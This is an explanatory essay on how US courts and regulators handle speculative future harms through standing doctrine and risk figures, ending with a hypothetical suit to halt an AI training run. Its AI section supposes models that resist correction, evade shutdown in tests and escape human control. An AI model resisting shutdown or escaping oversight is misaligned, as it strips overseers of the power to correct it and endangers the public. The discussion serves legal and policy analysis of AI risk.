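# Speculative and Certainly Impending Harm: How Courts and Regulators Treat Risks That Have Not Yet Come About, and What This Means for AI Risk

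## How a legal claim about future harm is tested

Courts and regulators sometimes have to decide what to do about harm that has not happened yet and may never happen. For example, a town's well contains a suspected carcinogen but nobody has fallen ill, or a company loses its customers' data but no thief has used it yet. One side wants a judge or an official to act on the risk, and the other replies that the risk is speculative. US law has several doctrines for sorting such claims, most of which judges developed in disputes over pollution, surveillance, dangerous workplaces and similar matters. People who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe now face the same doctrines. They are in an awkward position because their evidence comes mainly from reasoning about what future systems might do, while the risks judges know best come with figures from exposure studies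 or accident records.

If a factory's solvent leaks into a well and a healthy resident sues, her case can fail at four points. The judge may find that she has no standing, meaning she is the wrong person to bring the suit, because she has not been harmed and is not about to be. The factory may have committed no legal wrong against her, if her state's law compensates only people who fall ill and not those who have become more likely to fall ill. The judge may stop her toxicologist from testifying. If the toxicologist does testify, the jury may still find that the resident has not proved her case to the required probability.

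The Supreme Court now keeps standing and legal wrong far apart, as *The New Standing Doctrine, Judicial Federalism, and the Problem of Forumless Claims* (Flaherty and Ogren, 2025) shows. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting agency's software had wrongly marked thousands of people as potential threats to national security. They all sued under a federal statute that requires such agencies to follow reasonable procedures. The agency had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses, and the Court let those people claim damages. The false entries on the other 6,332 had never left the agency's files, so the Court held that those people had no standing on that claim, regardless of the statute. It added that a risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction (an order to stop), but not a claim for damages if the harm never happened.

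Expert witnesses matter more in these cases than in most because jurors cannot observe a harm that has not happened yet, such as a future cancer. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the side offering an expert to satisfy the judge that the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data and comes from reliable methods (the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces gives the current wording in *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*). *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) is the leading case on how closely a judge may examine the step from an expert's data to the conclusion.

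The usual standard of proof in a civil case is the "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously confirmed this default in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over overtime pay, and explained that it divides the risk of a mistaken verdict about equally between the two sides. Judges demand more, usually "clear and convincing evidence", where a statute or the Constitution requires it, or in rare cases where the government takes drastic action against an individual, such as revoking citizenship.

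Whether the resident at the well can meet the standard depends on what she has to prove. Suppose the solvent gives her a 1 per cent chance of cancer. If she must show that she will get cancer, she loses, because 1 per cent is far below one half. If her state treats the added risk as a wrong in itself, she only has to show that the 1 per cent figure is probably right, and the same evidence may be enough.

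### Standing and the separation of powers

Article III of the US Constitution gives the federal courts power over "Cases" and "Controversies", and the Supreme Court derives the requirement of standing from those two words. The classic statement of the requirement is in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), which set out three elements. The person suing must have an injury in fact, meaning a harm that is concrete, personal to her, and either actual or imminent. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, or be about to cause it. And a ruling in her favour must be likely to remedy the injury.

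The U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) shows most clearly how this works for a future harm. In 2016 and 2021 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had loosened its rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug. Doctors and medical associations who opposed abortion sued. They did not prescribe or use the drug, so they had to show that the FDA's decision would injure them in some other way. Among other arguments, they said that looser rules would cause more complications, which would bring more patients to emergency rooms, where doctors would lose time for other patients, face more lawsuits and perhaps pay more for insurance. All nine justices found this chain of events too speculative and too weakly supported by the evidence.

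The opinion describes two ways a causal chain can fail. A link is speculative if nobody can predict how other people will react to what the government does. It is attenuated if the effect is too far downstream, even if it is predictable. The Court said an imminent injury is one "likely to occur soon". In a footnote, it acknowledged that when someone challenges the regulation of somebody else, imminence and causation are much the same question, namely whether the decision is likely to hurt the challenger. A business can often meet this test when it sues over the regulation of its competitor, as can a hiker who sues over the management of a forest.

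The justices base this filter on the separation of powers, the division of work between Congress, the President and the courts. They point to 1793, when President Washington asked the Court for a legal opinion and it told him that federal courts do not give advice. In their view, elected officials should decide what the public interest requires, and a court that took complaints from any of 330 million citizens would be doing that work for them. The Court accepts that judges will therefore settle some legal questions late and others never, and it does not consider the lack of anyone else who could sue a reason to let these plaintiffs sue.

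A widely shared harm can still be particular to each person who suffers it, according to a federal appeals court's ruling in *Baur v. Veneman* (2003), which the law professor Diana Winters cites in *False Certainty* (2013). The danger of a catastrophe that would strike everybody therefore isn't necessarily a general grievance, though it can look like one. The plaintiff's complaint must still amount to more than wanting the government to behave differently.

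The doctrine has many critics. *The Court Continues to Confuse Standing* argues that the three-part test is a modern invention, and that for more than 150 years federal judges took every case Congress had validly given them, with clearer results. Winters objects that a judge who rules a plaintiff's added risk too small is deciding how much risk people must accept, which is the kind of legislative choice that standing was supposed to keep away from judges.

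The justices seem uneasy about forecasting. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026) concerned a congressman who objected to the counting of postal ballots that arrive after election day. The lower court had rejected his suit, noting that he had won his last race with 75 per cent of the vote and so had little to fear. Five justices let him sue without showing that he might lose. They said that a candidate has a stake in a lawful count, and that a test based on his chances would turn judges into "political prognosticators". This seems at odds with the mifepristone case, where every justice wanted proof that an injury was likely. Elections may be a special case. Still, *Bost* shows the practical advantage of identifying a present injury, because judges then don't have to predict anything.

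### Outside the federal courts

The Supreme Court said in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989) that Article III binds only federal courts, so state courts may hear claims, including claims under federal law, that a federal judge would have to dismiss. Many choose not to. Flaherty and Ogren count 22 states, including California and Texas, whose standing rules repeat the language of *Lujan*, and about half of all Americans live in those states. North Carolina's Supreme Court, however, has rejected the injury-in-fact requirement and instead asks whether the defendant has infringed a legal right, as Strotman (2023) describes in *No Harm, No Problem (In State Court)*. She thinks other states should do the same, because the requirement exists to restrain federal judges and serves no such purpose in state courts.

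Two climate cases brought by young people show the gap. In *Held v. State of Montana* (2024), sixteen plaintiffs, aged 2 to 18 when they sued, challenged a state law that stopped agencies from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews. Montana's constitution guarantees "a clean and healthful environment". The Montana Supreme Court read that guarantee as "anticipatory and preventative", so people can invoke it before the damage occurs. According to the court's synopsis (Montana Supreme Court, 2024), an injury to the constitutional right was enough for standing, though one justice dissented on that point.

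In June 2026 a panel of the Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, upheld the dismissal of a case in which children and young adults challenged three of President Trump's executive orders on energy. The panel said the plaintiffs could "only speculate" that the orders caused the agency actions they feared, as Bloomberg Government quotes it in *Trump Defeats Youth in Climate Change Suit on Energy Policy* (2026). It also said that judges should not supervise government energy policy, as Inside Climate News reports in *Appeals Court Affirms Dismissal of Youth Climate Case Against Trump*.

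The comparison is imperfect. The Montana plaintiffs challenged a specific statute and proved at trial, with uncontradicted evidence, that climate change was already harming the state, while the federal plaintiffs challenged broad instructions that agencies had yet to carry out. But Montana's constitution also gave its judges a reason to act early that Article III does not give federal judges.

Courts in other countries have their own rules on who may sue. Agencies and legislatures have more freedom than courts, because they can act before anyone has been injured. The Clean Air Act, for example, tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list air pollutants that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". If someone with standing challenges a regulation, a court will normally overturn it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. A legislature can act on any risk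 its members find worrying enough, within constitutional limits. The Supreme Court directed the doctors in the mifepristone case to agencies and legislatures. This may have been little help, because the FDA had already rejected petitions that medical associations filed in 2002 and 2019.

### Measured and argument-derived probability

A measured probability rests on counted events, exposure studies or tested models. The cancer risk from the well is an example, and Winters describes the four steps US agencies would use to calculate it. Scientists first establish whether the solvent can cause cancer. They then work out how the risk changes with the dose and how much of the solvent people take in, and finally they combine the figures. Suppose rats on a high dose develop ten extra tumours per hundred animals, and the residents take in a tenth of that dose relative to their body size. If risk is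 proportional to dose, a lifetime of drinking from the well adds a cancer risk of 1 in 100.

An argument-derived probability rests on reasoning about mechanisms, or on expert judgement, where the event has never occurred. Take the chance that a future AI system escapes control, in the sense that people permanently lose the ability to correct it or shut it down. There are no past cases to count. A forecaster can break the question into parts instead. Say she gives a 50 per cent chance that developers build a system capable of resisting them, a 20 per cent chance that such a system would act on aims they did not intend, and a 10 per cent chance that the safeguards would then fail. Multiplied together, these also come to 1 in 100. (All the figures here are invented, for the rats as well.)

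The two results look the same, but a doubter can check the first by testing the well again, repeating the rat study or looking for extra cancers in other towns with the same solvent. The doubter can mostly only argue against the AI estimate. A colleague who prefers probabilities of 80, 50 and 50 per cent gets 1 in 5, which is twenty times higher, and there is no record they could use to tell which estimate is nearer the truth.

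Most estimates combine measurement with assumption. The straight line from rats to people was an assumption; if the body copes harmlessly with small doses, the added risk at the well could be zero. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, identified more than fifty points in a risk assessment that require policy judgement. Agencies make these judgements differently, and the EPA generally leans towards caution. AI forecasts also rest partly on measurement, since testers can count how often an existing model gets around a restriction. Extending that result to a more capable system depends on argument. It therefore helps to ask which steps in an estimate were measured and how much the result depends on the others.

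Judges still like numbers. Winters says this is because numbers look objective, help judges who have no scientific training, and seem to keep courts out of politics. Some federal courts require a plaintiff to quantify her added risk before they will hear her case. Winters would drop that requirement and have courts hear anyone who can show a credible risk to herself, leaving the strength of the evidence for later in the case. Her approach would appeal to people whose risks nobody can measure, but it would give judges less information for deciding which risks are credible.

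### The law's words for probability

Lawyers have a few phrases for how probable or how serious a harm must be. Judges and officials use them to settle different questions, although the phrases sound like points on a single scale.

| Phrase | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|
| Certainly impending | Whether a threatened injury is close enough for a federal lawsuit, in the strictest version of the test |
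| Substantial risk | The same, in a looser version |
| Likely | Whether the plaintiff has shown injury, causation and a useful remedy |
| More likely than not | Whether a party has proved a disputed fact, or shown that its expert's testimony is reliable enough |
| Significant | Whether a workplace danger is large enough to regulate |
| Material | Whether a harm, or a risk of one, is serious enough to count |

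Of the phrases courts use to describe how likely a future harm must be, only "more likely than not" has an accepted number, and courts rarely attach one to the others. "Certainly impending" comes from *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), a surveillance case. A year later the Court wrote that either a "certainly impending" harm or a "substantial risk" of harm may suffice, but it did not say how large a substantial risk is. Marty Lederman examines the Court's sentence in SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List, Clapper footnote 5* (2014).

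The lead opinion in the Benzene case (1980), about a chemical in workplaces, used three of the phrases in one sentence. It required the regulator to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure posed a "significant risk" of "material health impairment". The first phrase sets how strong the proof must be, "significant" describes the size of the risk, and "material" describes how serious the illness is. A regulator can therefore succeed by proving that a significant risk probably exists, even if a worker's chance of falling ill is far below 50%.

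## Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013): when a threatened injury is close enough to sue over

Clapper, a case about wiretapping, gave the phrase "certainly impending" the force it has today. In 2008 Congress widened the government's power to collect the phone calls and emails of foreigners abroad. Until then, an agency that wanted to do this from inside the United States had to convince the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that each target was probably a foreign power or its agent. Under the new provision, section 1881a, the agency could ask the court to approve general procedures for choosing targets, who no longer had to be foreign powers or their agents. The law barred the agency from targeting Americans, but recording a target's calls also records any Americans on the line.

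A group of American lawyers, journalists and human rights researchers sued on the day the law was enacted, and their case reached the Supreme Court as *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Their work involved talking to people the government might well want to monitor. One of them, the lawyer Scott McKay, had represented Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, a detainee at Guantánamo Bay, and Sami Al-Hussayen, who was acquitted of terrorism charges in 2004. McKay said that the government had intercepted about 10,000 phone calls and 20,000 emails involving Al-Hussayen under the older law. None of the plaintiffs could show that their conversations had been intercepted under the new law. An appeals court still let them sue because it found an "objectively reasonable likelihood" that their communications would be intercepted at some point. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four.

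### The five links

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, broke the plaintiffs' fear into five events, all of which had to happen:

1. The government decides to target the foreigners the plaintiffs talk to.
2. It chooses section 1881a for the job over its other surveillance powers.
3. The surveillance court approves.
4. The government succeeds in intercepting the foreigners' communications.
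5. The plaintiffs are party to some of what it intercepts.

Alito considered the whole chain speculative. The plaintiffs did not know how officials picked their targets, and the law permitted surveillance without requiring it. The second link also created a problem with causation, because the plaintiffs could not trace an injury to section 1881a if agencies might have listened in under some other power. On the third link, Alito cited the Court's reluctance to guess how independent decision-makers, in this case federal judges, will use their judgement.

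A long chain of events can be unlikely even when each event is likely. The majority offered no figures, but suppose, for illustration, that each of the five events has an 80 per cent chance and that they are independent. The chance that all five happen is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. For that chance to exceed one half, each event would need a probability of about 87 per cent.

The calculation probably understates the risk to these plaintiffs. The links weren't really independent, because a government that badly wants to know what a terrorism suspect's relatives are saying has a motive that makes several of the events more likely together. If the five events always happened or failed together, the chance of all five would be 80 per cent. The calculation also covers only one opportunity for interception, and the plaintiffs made calls all the time. If each of 50 calls independently had only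 a 5 per cent chance of being intercepted, the chance of at least one interception would be about 92 per cent.

Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent follows similar lines, though without a formula. He found it very likely that the government would intercept at least some of the plaintiffs' conversations. The new law covered conversations of that kind, and the government had strong reasons to listen, had listened before, and had the equipment. As for the third link, the government made 1,676 applications to the surveillance court in 2011 and withdrew two, and the court approved the rest. Breyer compared the majority's doubts to those of someone who sees pouring rain and suggests that a special chemical may keep the streets dry, and he thought such a person should have to show that the chemical exists.

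Some of Breyer's evidence was a matter of record, so *Clapper* does not simply show a preference for measured probability over argument. The plaintiffs' biggest problem seems to have been that the remaining steps depended on the discretion of officials working in secret. The majority said that it checks standing with particular rigour when a case asks judges to strike down an act of another branch of government, and that it has often turned away challenges involving intelligence.

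### Paying to avoid the harm

The plaintiffs also argued that they had already been harmed, whether or not anyone was listening, because fear of surveillance forced them to avoid certain calls and to travel so that they could talk in person. Alito replied that people "cannot manufacture standing" by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm. Otherwise a plaintiff could avoid having to show that the harm will happen, and show only that the fear is reasonable, "for the price of a plane ticket", as an appeals judge had put it.

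This reasoning has some force, since a rule that accepted any sensible precaution would leave little of the imminence requirement. But, awkwardly, it means that a person's precautions help her establish standing only if the danger was already large enough to sue over, when she hardly needs the help. The lawyers' precautions also weren't really optional. The law professor Richard Re, in *Standing in and after Bost*, recalls that Justice Anthony Kennedy, who joined the majority, had said at oral argument that a lawyer who spoke to some of these clients by phone would be committing malpractice.

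Breyer thought an earlier case, *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), was virtually identical. Farmers who grew conventional alfalfa had challenged the government's decision to deregulate a genetically engineered variety because they feared bees would carry the engineered gene into their crops. The Court let them sue because they would have to pay for testing and preventive measures, and those costs counted as an injury even if the gene never reached their fields.

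Alito distinguished the two cases by their evidence. The farmers had shown that growers were planting the engineered seed in all the major seed-producing areas, that bees have a range of at least two to ten miles, and that the farms lay well within that range. The lawyers, he wrote, relied on "mere conjecture about possible governmental actions".

### How "enough" became "required"

The phrase "certainly impending" originally helped plaintiffs. In *Pennsylvania v. West Virginia* (1923), neighbouring states sued over a West Virginia law that threatened their supply of natural gas. The Court let them sue before the gas stopped, writing that "If the injury is certainly impending that is enough." It did not say whether a less certain injury might also be enough. As late as 1979, in *Babbitt v. Farm Workers*, the Court repeated the sentence in the same sense and required the plaintiffs to show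 only a "realistic danger" of injury.

*Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990) turned "certainly impending" into a requirement. A prisoner on death row wanted to contest the death sentence of another man who had chosen not to appeal. He argued that the missing appeal would skew the database the state used to compare death sentences. This could hurt him only if he won a new trial, was sentenced to death again, and then lost his appeal because of the skewed comparison. The Court held that he lacked standing because a threatened injury *must be* certainly impending, and Alito took his rule in *Clapper* from that opinion.

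Breyer objected that the result in *Whitmore* would have been the same under a looser test, because the events the prisoner feared were so unlikely. He wrote that he had examined quite a few standing cases and found none where the phrase "certainly impending" supported the majority's result. In his view, "certainly" only emphasises "impending", which often refers to timing. He argued that a court would surely hear homeowners whose neighbour was unlawfully building dams, even if the risk of a flood was 60 per cent rather than 90. He suggested "reasonable probability" or "high probability" as the true standard.

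In the majority's fifth footnote, Alito acknowledged that the Court has not always required literal certainty. It has sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, which may reasonably lead people to spend money to avoid it. His first example was *Monsanto*. He did not decide whether this standard differs from the stricter "certainly impending" one, which he misquoted as "clearly impending," because the plaintiffs would fail both.

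A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a unanimous Court joined the two phrases with an "or". Ohio made it a crime to publish certain false statements about candidates. An anti-abortion group wanted to accuse a congressman of having voted for taxpayer-funded abortion by supporting the Affordable Care Act, and he had complained to the state's elections commission about the same accusation before. The Court let the group challenge the law without waiting for a prosecution. As in *Monsanto*, the plaintiffs could support their argument with evidence of what had already happened. A commission panel had previously found probable cause against the group, and the commission dealt with some 20 to 80 such complaints a year.

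### Damages, injunctions and acts of Congress

A plaintiff who can show a substantial risk still has to ask for the right remedy. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the case of the false security alerts in credit files, the Supreme Court majority ruled out damages for a risk alone. It reasoned that a victim can sue if the harm occurs, and that if it never does, she has lost nothing that money should replace. Its example was a woman driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue him if he hits her, but not over the risk alone if she gets home safely.

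The majority did not decide whether distress from knowing about a risk would count as an injury. The people whose files had stayed inside the company couldn't rely on such distress, because they had not shown that they knew about the alerts.

The plaintiffs also relied on the statute, which gave them a right to sue. The majority answered that Congress can give legal force to harms that already exist, but it "may not simply enact an injury into existence". If Congress gave every American a right to clean air and the right to collect $100 from any business that broke a pollution law anywhere in the country, people whom the pollution never touched still could not sue in federal court. By the same reasoning, a statute declaring unsafe AI training an injury to every citizen would not by itself let an ordinary citizen sue in federal court.

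### Stolen data as a test of the phrases

Data breach cases show how judges apply these phrases in practice, because they often involve personal details that someone has taken but mostly not yet misused. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court's TransUnion Ruling Curbs Consumer Privacy Claims* (2021) pointed to such suits as one place the *TransUnion* problem would arise. The appeals courts had disagreed about such cases for years.

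In *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus* (2015), hackers had exposed about 350,000 payment cards in an attack on a department store, and thieves had so far used about 9,200 of them. The Seventh Circuit let the customers sue, including those who had no fraudulent charges, because it inferred that the hackers had stolen the data to misuse it. The court found an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of injury, a standard that *Clapper* had rejected two years before.

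The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Beck v. McDonald* (2017). A laptop holding the records of about 7,400 patients had disappeared from a veterans' hospital and was probably stolen. The plaintiffs alleged that 33 per cent of the people affected would suffer identity theft. The judges replied that, even if this were true, about two thirds would not, and that the figure fell far short of showing a substantial risk.

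One court refused to hear people who claimed a 33 per cent chance of harm, while another accepted people from a group in which fewer than 3 per cent of the cards had yet seen fraud, though more might have followed. The percentages didn't decide these cases. The thief's purpose mattered more, because someone who hacks a store wants the card numbers, while someone who steals a laptop may only want the laptop.

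In *McMorris v. Carlos Lopez & Associates* (2021), the Second Circuit in New York argued that the courts disagreed less than people thought. It asked whether someone had deliberately targeted the data, whether any of it had been misused, and how sensitive it was. These factors explain most of the results, but it is still hard to see why a one-in-three chance of identity theft isn't "substantial" in the ordinary sense of the word.

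After *TransUnion*, victims who want damages must show more than a risk of future harm. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), a criminal gang had posted a former employee's data on the dark web. The Third Circuit held that a plaintiff facing a substantial risk can sue for damages if the risk has also caused current harm, such as distress or the cost of credit monitoring. Spending on precautions, which *Clapper* had rejected as a basis for suing, can therefore count, but only for people whose risk is already substantial.

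### The latest rulings

The mifepristone case of 2024 depended on whether other people's reactions were predictable or speculative. The Supreme Court was generous to the plaintiffs on that question in *Diamond Alternative Energy, LLC v. EPA* (2025). The EPA had approved California rules that made carmakers sell more electric vehicles, and producers of gasoline and other fuels sued. Winning would help them only if carmakers, who were not the ones suing, responded by building more gasoline cars. The majority thought this response was predictable. It did not require an economist's report or sworn statements from carmakers, and said that even one dollar of extra revenue would be enough.

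The majority relied on common sense about markets and on California's own estimates that its rules would cut demand for gasoline by more than $1 billion in 2020 and more than $10 billion in 2030. Those estimates made it hard for California to persuade the justices that striking down the rules would change nothing. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson complained in dissent that the Court does not apply standing doctrine even-handedly. A reader of *Clapper* may sympathise, since the motives of intelligence agencies are about as easy to infer as those of carmakers. But the fuel producers had better documents than the *Clapper* plaintiffs, and they were claiming an ordinary financial loss.

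In January 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court had a chance to reconsider precaution costs in *Bost*, the postal-ballot case, because the congressman's campaign was paying poll watchers to monitor late ballots. The majority did not rely on that expense, but Justices Amy Coney Barrett and Elena Kagan would have let him sue because of it, following *Monsanto*. Barrett noted that campaigns send poll watchers as standard practice, and that one brief had called it "political malpractice" not to. The majority objected that a candidate who paid his watchers a penny could then sue, while one who used volunteers could not. Jackson, again in dissent, said that Barrett's theory would let candidates "spend their way" into court.

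The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, pointed out that under *Clapper* the expense could look self-inflicted, because nothing Illinois had done required anyone to hire poll watchers. Re reads Barrett's opinion as a sign that *Clapper* is weakening as a precedent, and he reports that Alito himself has complained that lower courts read it too broadly. *Clapper* may be weakening, but only two justices took Barrett's approach. The majority repeated the rule from footnote 5 that the money must go towards avoiding a substantial risk of some independent harm.

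In April 2026 the justices again found a present injury, ruling unanimously for a religious nonprofit whose donor information New Jersey's attorney general had demanded. The lower courts had seen no injury yet because no court had forced the nonprofit to hand anything over. The justices held that such a demand itself deters people from associating, according to Jenner & Block's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* had also complained of a deterrent effect, but the government had never sent them a demand.

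### A suit to stop the training of an AI model

Suppose a woman asks a federal court to stop a company from training its next AI model because she fears that people will lose control of it and that she will be among those who die. Suppose also that some law gives her a claim. On one common version of the worry, she has to establish roughly this chain.

| Link | What it depends on | Evidence that could help her |
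|---|---|---|
| Training produces a model able to resist correction | The company's work and the technology | Results from earlier models and from partly trained versions |
| The model acts on aims nobody intended | The model's behaviour | Failure rates in realistic tests |
| The company puts the model to use anyway | The defendant's choice | Release plans, contracts, past releases |
| Outsiders give the model the access it needs and fail to stop it | Customers, governments and other third parties | Existing uses, records of incidents |
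| The loss of control reaches her | The scale of the disaster | Little, if the disaster is worldwide |
| An order against this company would reduce the danger | Rival developers | Evidence of how far behind the rivals are |

The fourth and sixth links depend on independent third parties, so they are the hardest to prove under *Clapper*. *Diamond* helps her with part of the fourth, since it is common sense that customers will connect a useful model to their systems. But it is also common sense that rivals will carry on training, which weakens her case on the sixth. She could cite *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), where the Court let a state sue over car emissions because a partial reduction was enough, even though growing emissions elsewhere might outweigh it. It is unclear whether delaying a catastrophe would count as a partial reduction.

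The company controls the third link and, unlike the rivals, would be the defendant. That isn't always enough, because the government was the defendant in *Clapper* and the majority still refused to predict its choices. A court would have much less to predict if the company had already announced a release date and signed up customers.

The second link is unusual because no human decides it. The model seems more like the bees in *Monsanto* than like another independent decision-maker, though a judge might treat it as the latter. The bees also acted on their own, and the farmers could sue because there was evidence of how far they fly. If testers found that a model evaded shutdown in a known share of realistic trials, she would have similar evidence. It would support only part of her case, because the step from a laboratory failure to a worldwide disaster would still rest on argument.

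She could also quote the public statement that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed in May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. After *Diamond*, a company whose chief executive had signed it would find it awkward to call the danger imaginary. Still, a risk can be worth reducing without being "substantial" in the legal sense, and the statement gave no estimate of the risk, whereas California had put a dollar figure on the effect of its rules.

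Much of the best evidence about an AI system's risks would be held by its developer. In *Clapper*, the Supreme Court rejected a suggestion that the government tell a judge in private whether it was listening to the plaintiffs, partly because a terrorist could use the same procedure to find out whether he was being watched. A private developer would have a weaker reason to keep its evidence secret. But a plaintiff would usually have to survive a motion to dismiss before she could demand the developer's documents. At that stage the judge assumes her factual allegations are true, so a complaint that cites specific test results would be far more likely to survive than one that describes general fears.

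A leak can quickly supply the evidence plaintiffs need for standing. *Foreign Surveillance and the Future of Standing to Sue Post-Clapper* (Nolan, 2013) describes news reports, published within months of *Clapper*, suggesting that the government was requiring particular telephone companies to hand over customer data. The American Civil Liberties Union, a customer of one of those companies, sued over the programme, and in 2015 the Second Circuit accepted its standing because the government had demonstrably collected its records. A whistleblower at an AI company might provide similar evidence for the first three links above, but no document could establish the behaviour of rivals.

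Even with good evidence, the plaintiff might show only a low overall probability of harm. The court in *Beck* found a 33 per cent chance of harm too low, and many people who worry about AI would put the chance that one particular training run ends in disaster far below that. The Court in *Clapper* did not say that judges should accept a smaller probability when the harm is greater. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. did say this in *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996), a case about wildfires that Breyer cited, and she would certainly rely on it. Her claim need not fail because everyone else would die too. But in 2010 another appeals court refused to hear the case of a man who feared that a particle collider would destroy the Earth, because it found his fear speculative.

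Under *TransUnion*, a plaintiff who sues over the risk of an AI catastrophe could get only an injunction, but no other remedy would be of any use to her. Waiting to see whether the risk comes true would work only if someone survived to sue.

A plaintiff worried about AI risk might do better to sue over a smaller injury. A bank that pays for extra security against AI-driven attacks, because its insurer insists and every other bank does the same, could try Barrett's argument from standard practice, but a person who builds a bunker could not. Living next to the data centre might help a plaintiff even more. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Alito Turns Article III On Its Head in Clapper v. Amnesty International* argued that a homeowner must surely be able to sue over a planned nuclear plant before her family has radiation poisoning. The Court had let such neighbours sue in *Duke Power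 v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), partly because the plant would give off radiation in normal operation. They could then challenge a law that capped the owners' liability for a nuclear accident, because, they said, nobody would build the plant without the cap. A neighbour who breathes the exhaust from a data centre's gas turbines could try the same approach against a government permit or subsidy that the AI training depends on.

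## NRDC v. EPA (2006): standing when the risk has been calculated

The lawyers in *Clapper* had no figures for the risk they faced. In *NRDC v. EPA*, a dispute about a pesticide, both sides had figures and relied on the same scientific model. The judges still ruled in March 2006 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, then reversed that ruling in August.

The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide gas that farmers inject into soil before planting. It damages the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation, so using more of it leads to more skin cancer and cataracts. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, required developed countries to stop producing it by 2005, except for amounts that the treaty's members agreed were critical. The members allowed the United States 7,659 metric tons of new supply for that year, and the EPA adopted a rule permitting all of it.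 The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group with about 490,000 members, objected that the country should have used up its stockpile first. It challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to national regulations.

### Two rulings from one set of figures

NRDC's expert estimated that the rule would cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts over 145 years. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), Judge A. Raymond Randolph divided the ten deaths by the US population of 293 million and then by 145, and found that each person had a 1 in 4.2 billion chance of dying from the rule in any one year. He also quoted the pesticide industry's expert, who said that even if NRDC's members otherwise lived forever, it would be about 12,000 years before the rule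 killed one of them. The court held that NRDC had no standing.

The same three judges withdrew this opinion less than six months later. The EPA's expert, who had built the model, had told them that yearly figures were impractical and a lifetime risk was more appropriate. The EPA put the lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer from the rule at 1 in 129,000 per person, and the industry's expert put it at 1 in 200,000. Randolph's second opinion (2006) held that either figure was enough for standing, because at those rates two to four of NRDC's members would get cancer. NRDC still lost, because the international decisions it accused the EPA of ignoring were not enforceable law in US courts.

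The "two to four" comes from dividing 490,000 members by 200,000 and by 129,000, which gives about 2.5 and 3.8. But the estimates the judges already had in March give nearly the same answer. The table below applies those estimates to a constant population of 293 million, as the court did.

| Harm | Risk per person per year | Risk per person over 145 years | Cases expected among NRDC's members over 145 years |
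|---|---|---|---|
| Death from skin cancer | 1 in 4.2 billion | 1 in 29 million | 0.017 |
| Cataract | 1 in 61 million | 1 in 419,000 | 1.2 |
| Non-fatal skin cancer | 1 in 21 million | 1 in 146,500 | 3.3 |

The March opinion also contains two errors. A footnote gives the chance of non-fatal skin cancer "over the next 145 years" as 1 in 21 million, but that is the chance in a single year. The chance over the whole period is 1 in 146,500, which lies between the two lifetime risks that the court accepted in August. Over a 75-year life the risk would be lower, about 1 in 283,000, but that still implies nearly two cases among the members. In calculating the 12,000 years, the court also counted deaths over 100 years and then spread them over 145. Using one period throughout gives about 8,700 years.

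The evidence hardly changed between March and August, and the result depended on which figure the judges used. The choice of harm mattered most. Even with all the members counted over the full 145 years, there was only about a 1 in 60 chance that any of them would die because of the rule. If the judges had counted skin cancers instead of deaths, the wait for the first case would have been about 43 years.

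The size of the group mattered too. With 490,000 members, the experts' lifetime figures imply a chance of between 91 and 98 per cent that at least one would get cancer because of the rule. For a club of 500 people, using the EPA's figure, the chance would be about 0.4 per cent, although each person's risk would be the same. Randolph did not make clear whether NRDC could sue because of the small risk to each member or because at least one member was almost certain to fall ill. He also left open whether any measurable increase in the risk of serious illness would be enough for standing.

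### The two-part test

A year later the D.C. Circuit tried to define how large a risk must be for standing. After a series of fatal tyre blowouts, Congress had told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to require a warning system for underinflated tyres. The agency ordered carmakers to fit a dashboard light that comes on within 20 minutes of a tyre falling 25 per cent below its recommended pressure. Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, thought the standard was too weak, partly because the system did not have to work with every replacement tyre. It said several hundred Americans a year, including some of its members, would be hurt in crashes that a stricter rule would prevent.

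In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), Judge Brett Kavanaugh set two conditions for suing over an increased risk. The agency's decision must substantially increase the risk of harm, and the resulting probability of harm must also be substantial. Kavanaugh later joined the Supreme Court and wrote its opinions in *TransUnion* and the mifepristone case.

A plaintiff can meet one condition and fail the other. In an example from the March opinion in *NRDC*, a rule doubles a risk of 1 in 100 billion. The increase is large in relative terms, but the resulting risk is still trivial. A smoker with a 15 per cent chance of lung cancer already faces a substantial risk, but she could not sue over a rule that raised it by 1 in 10 million.

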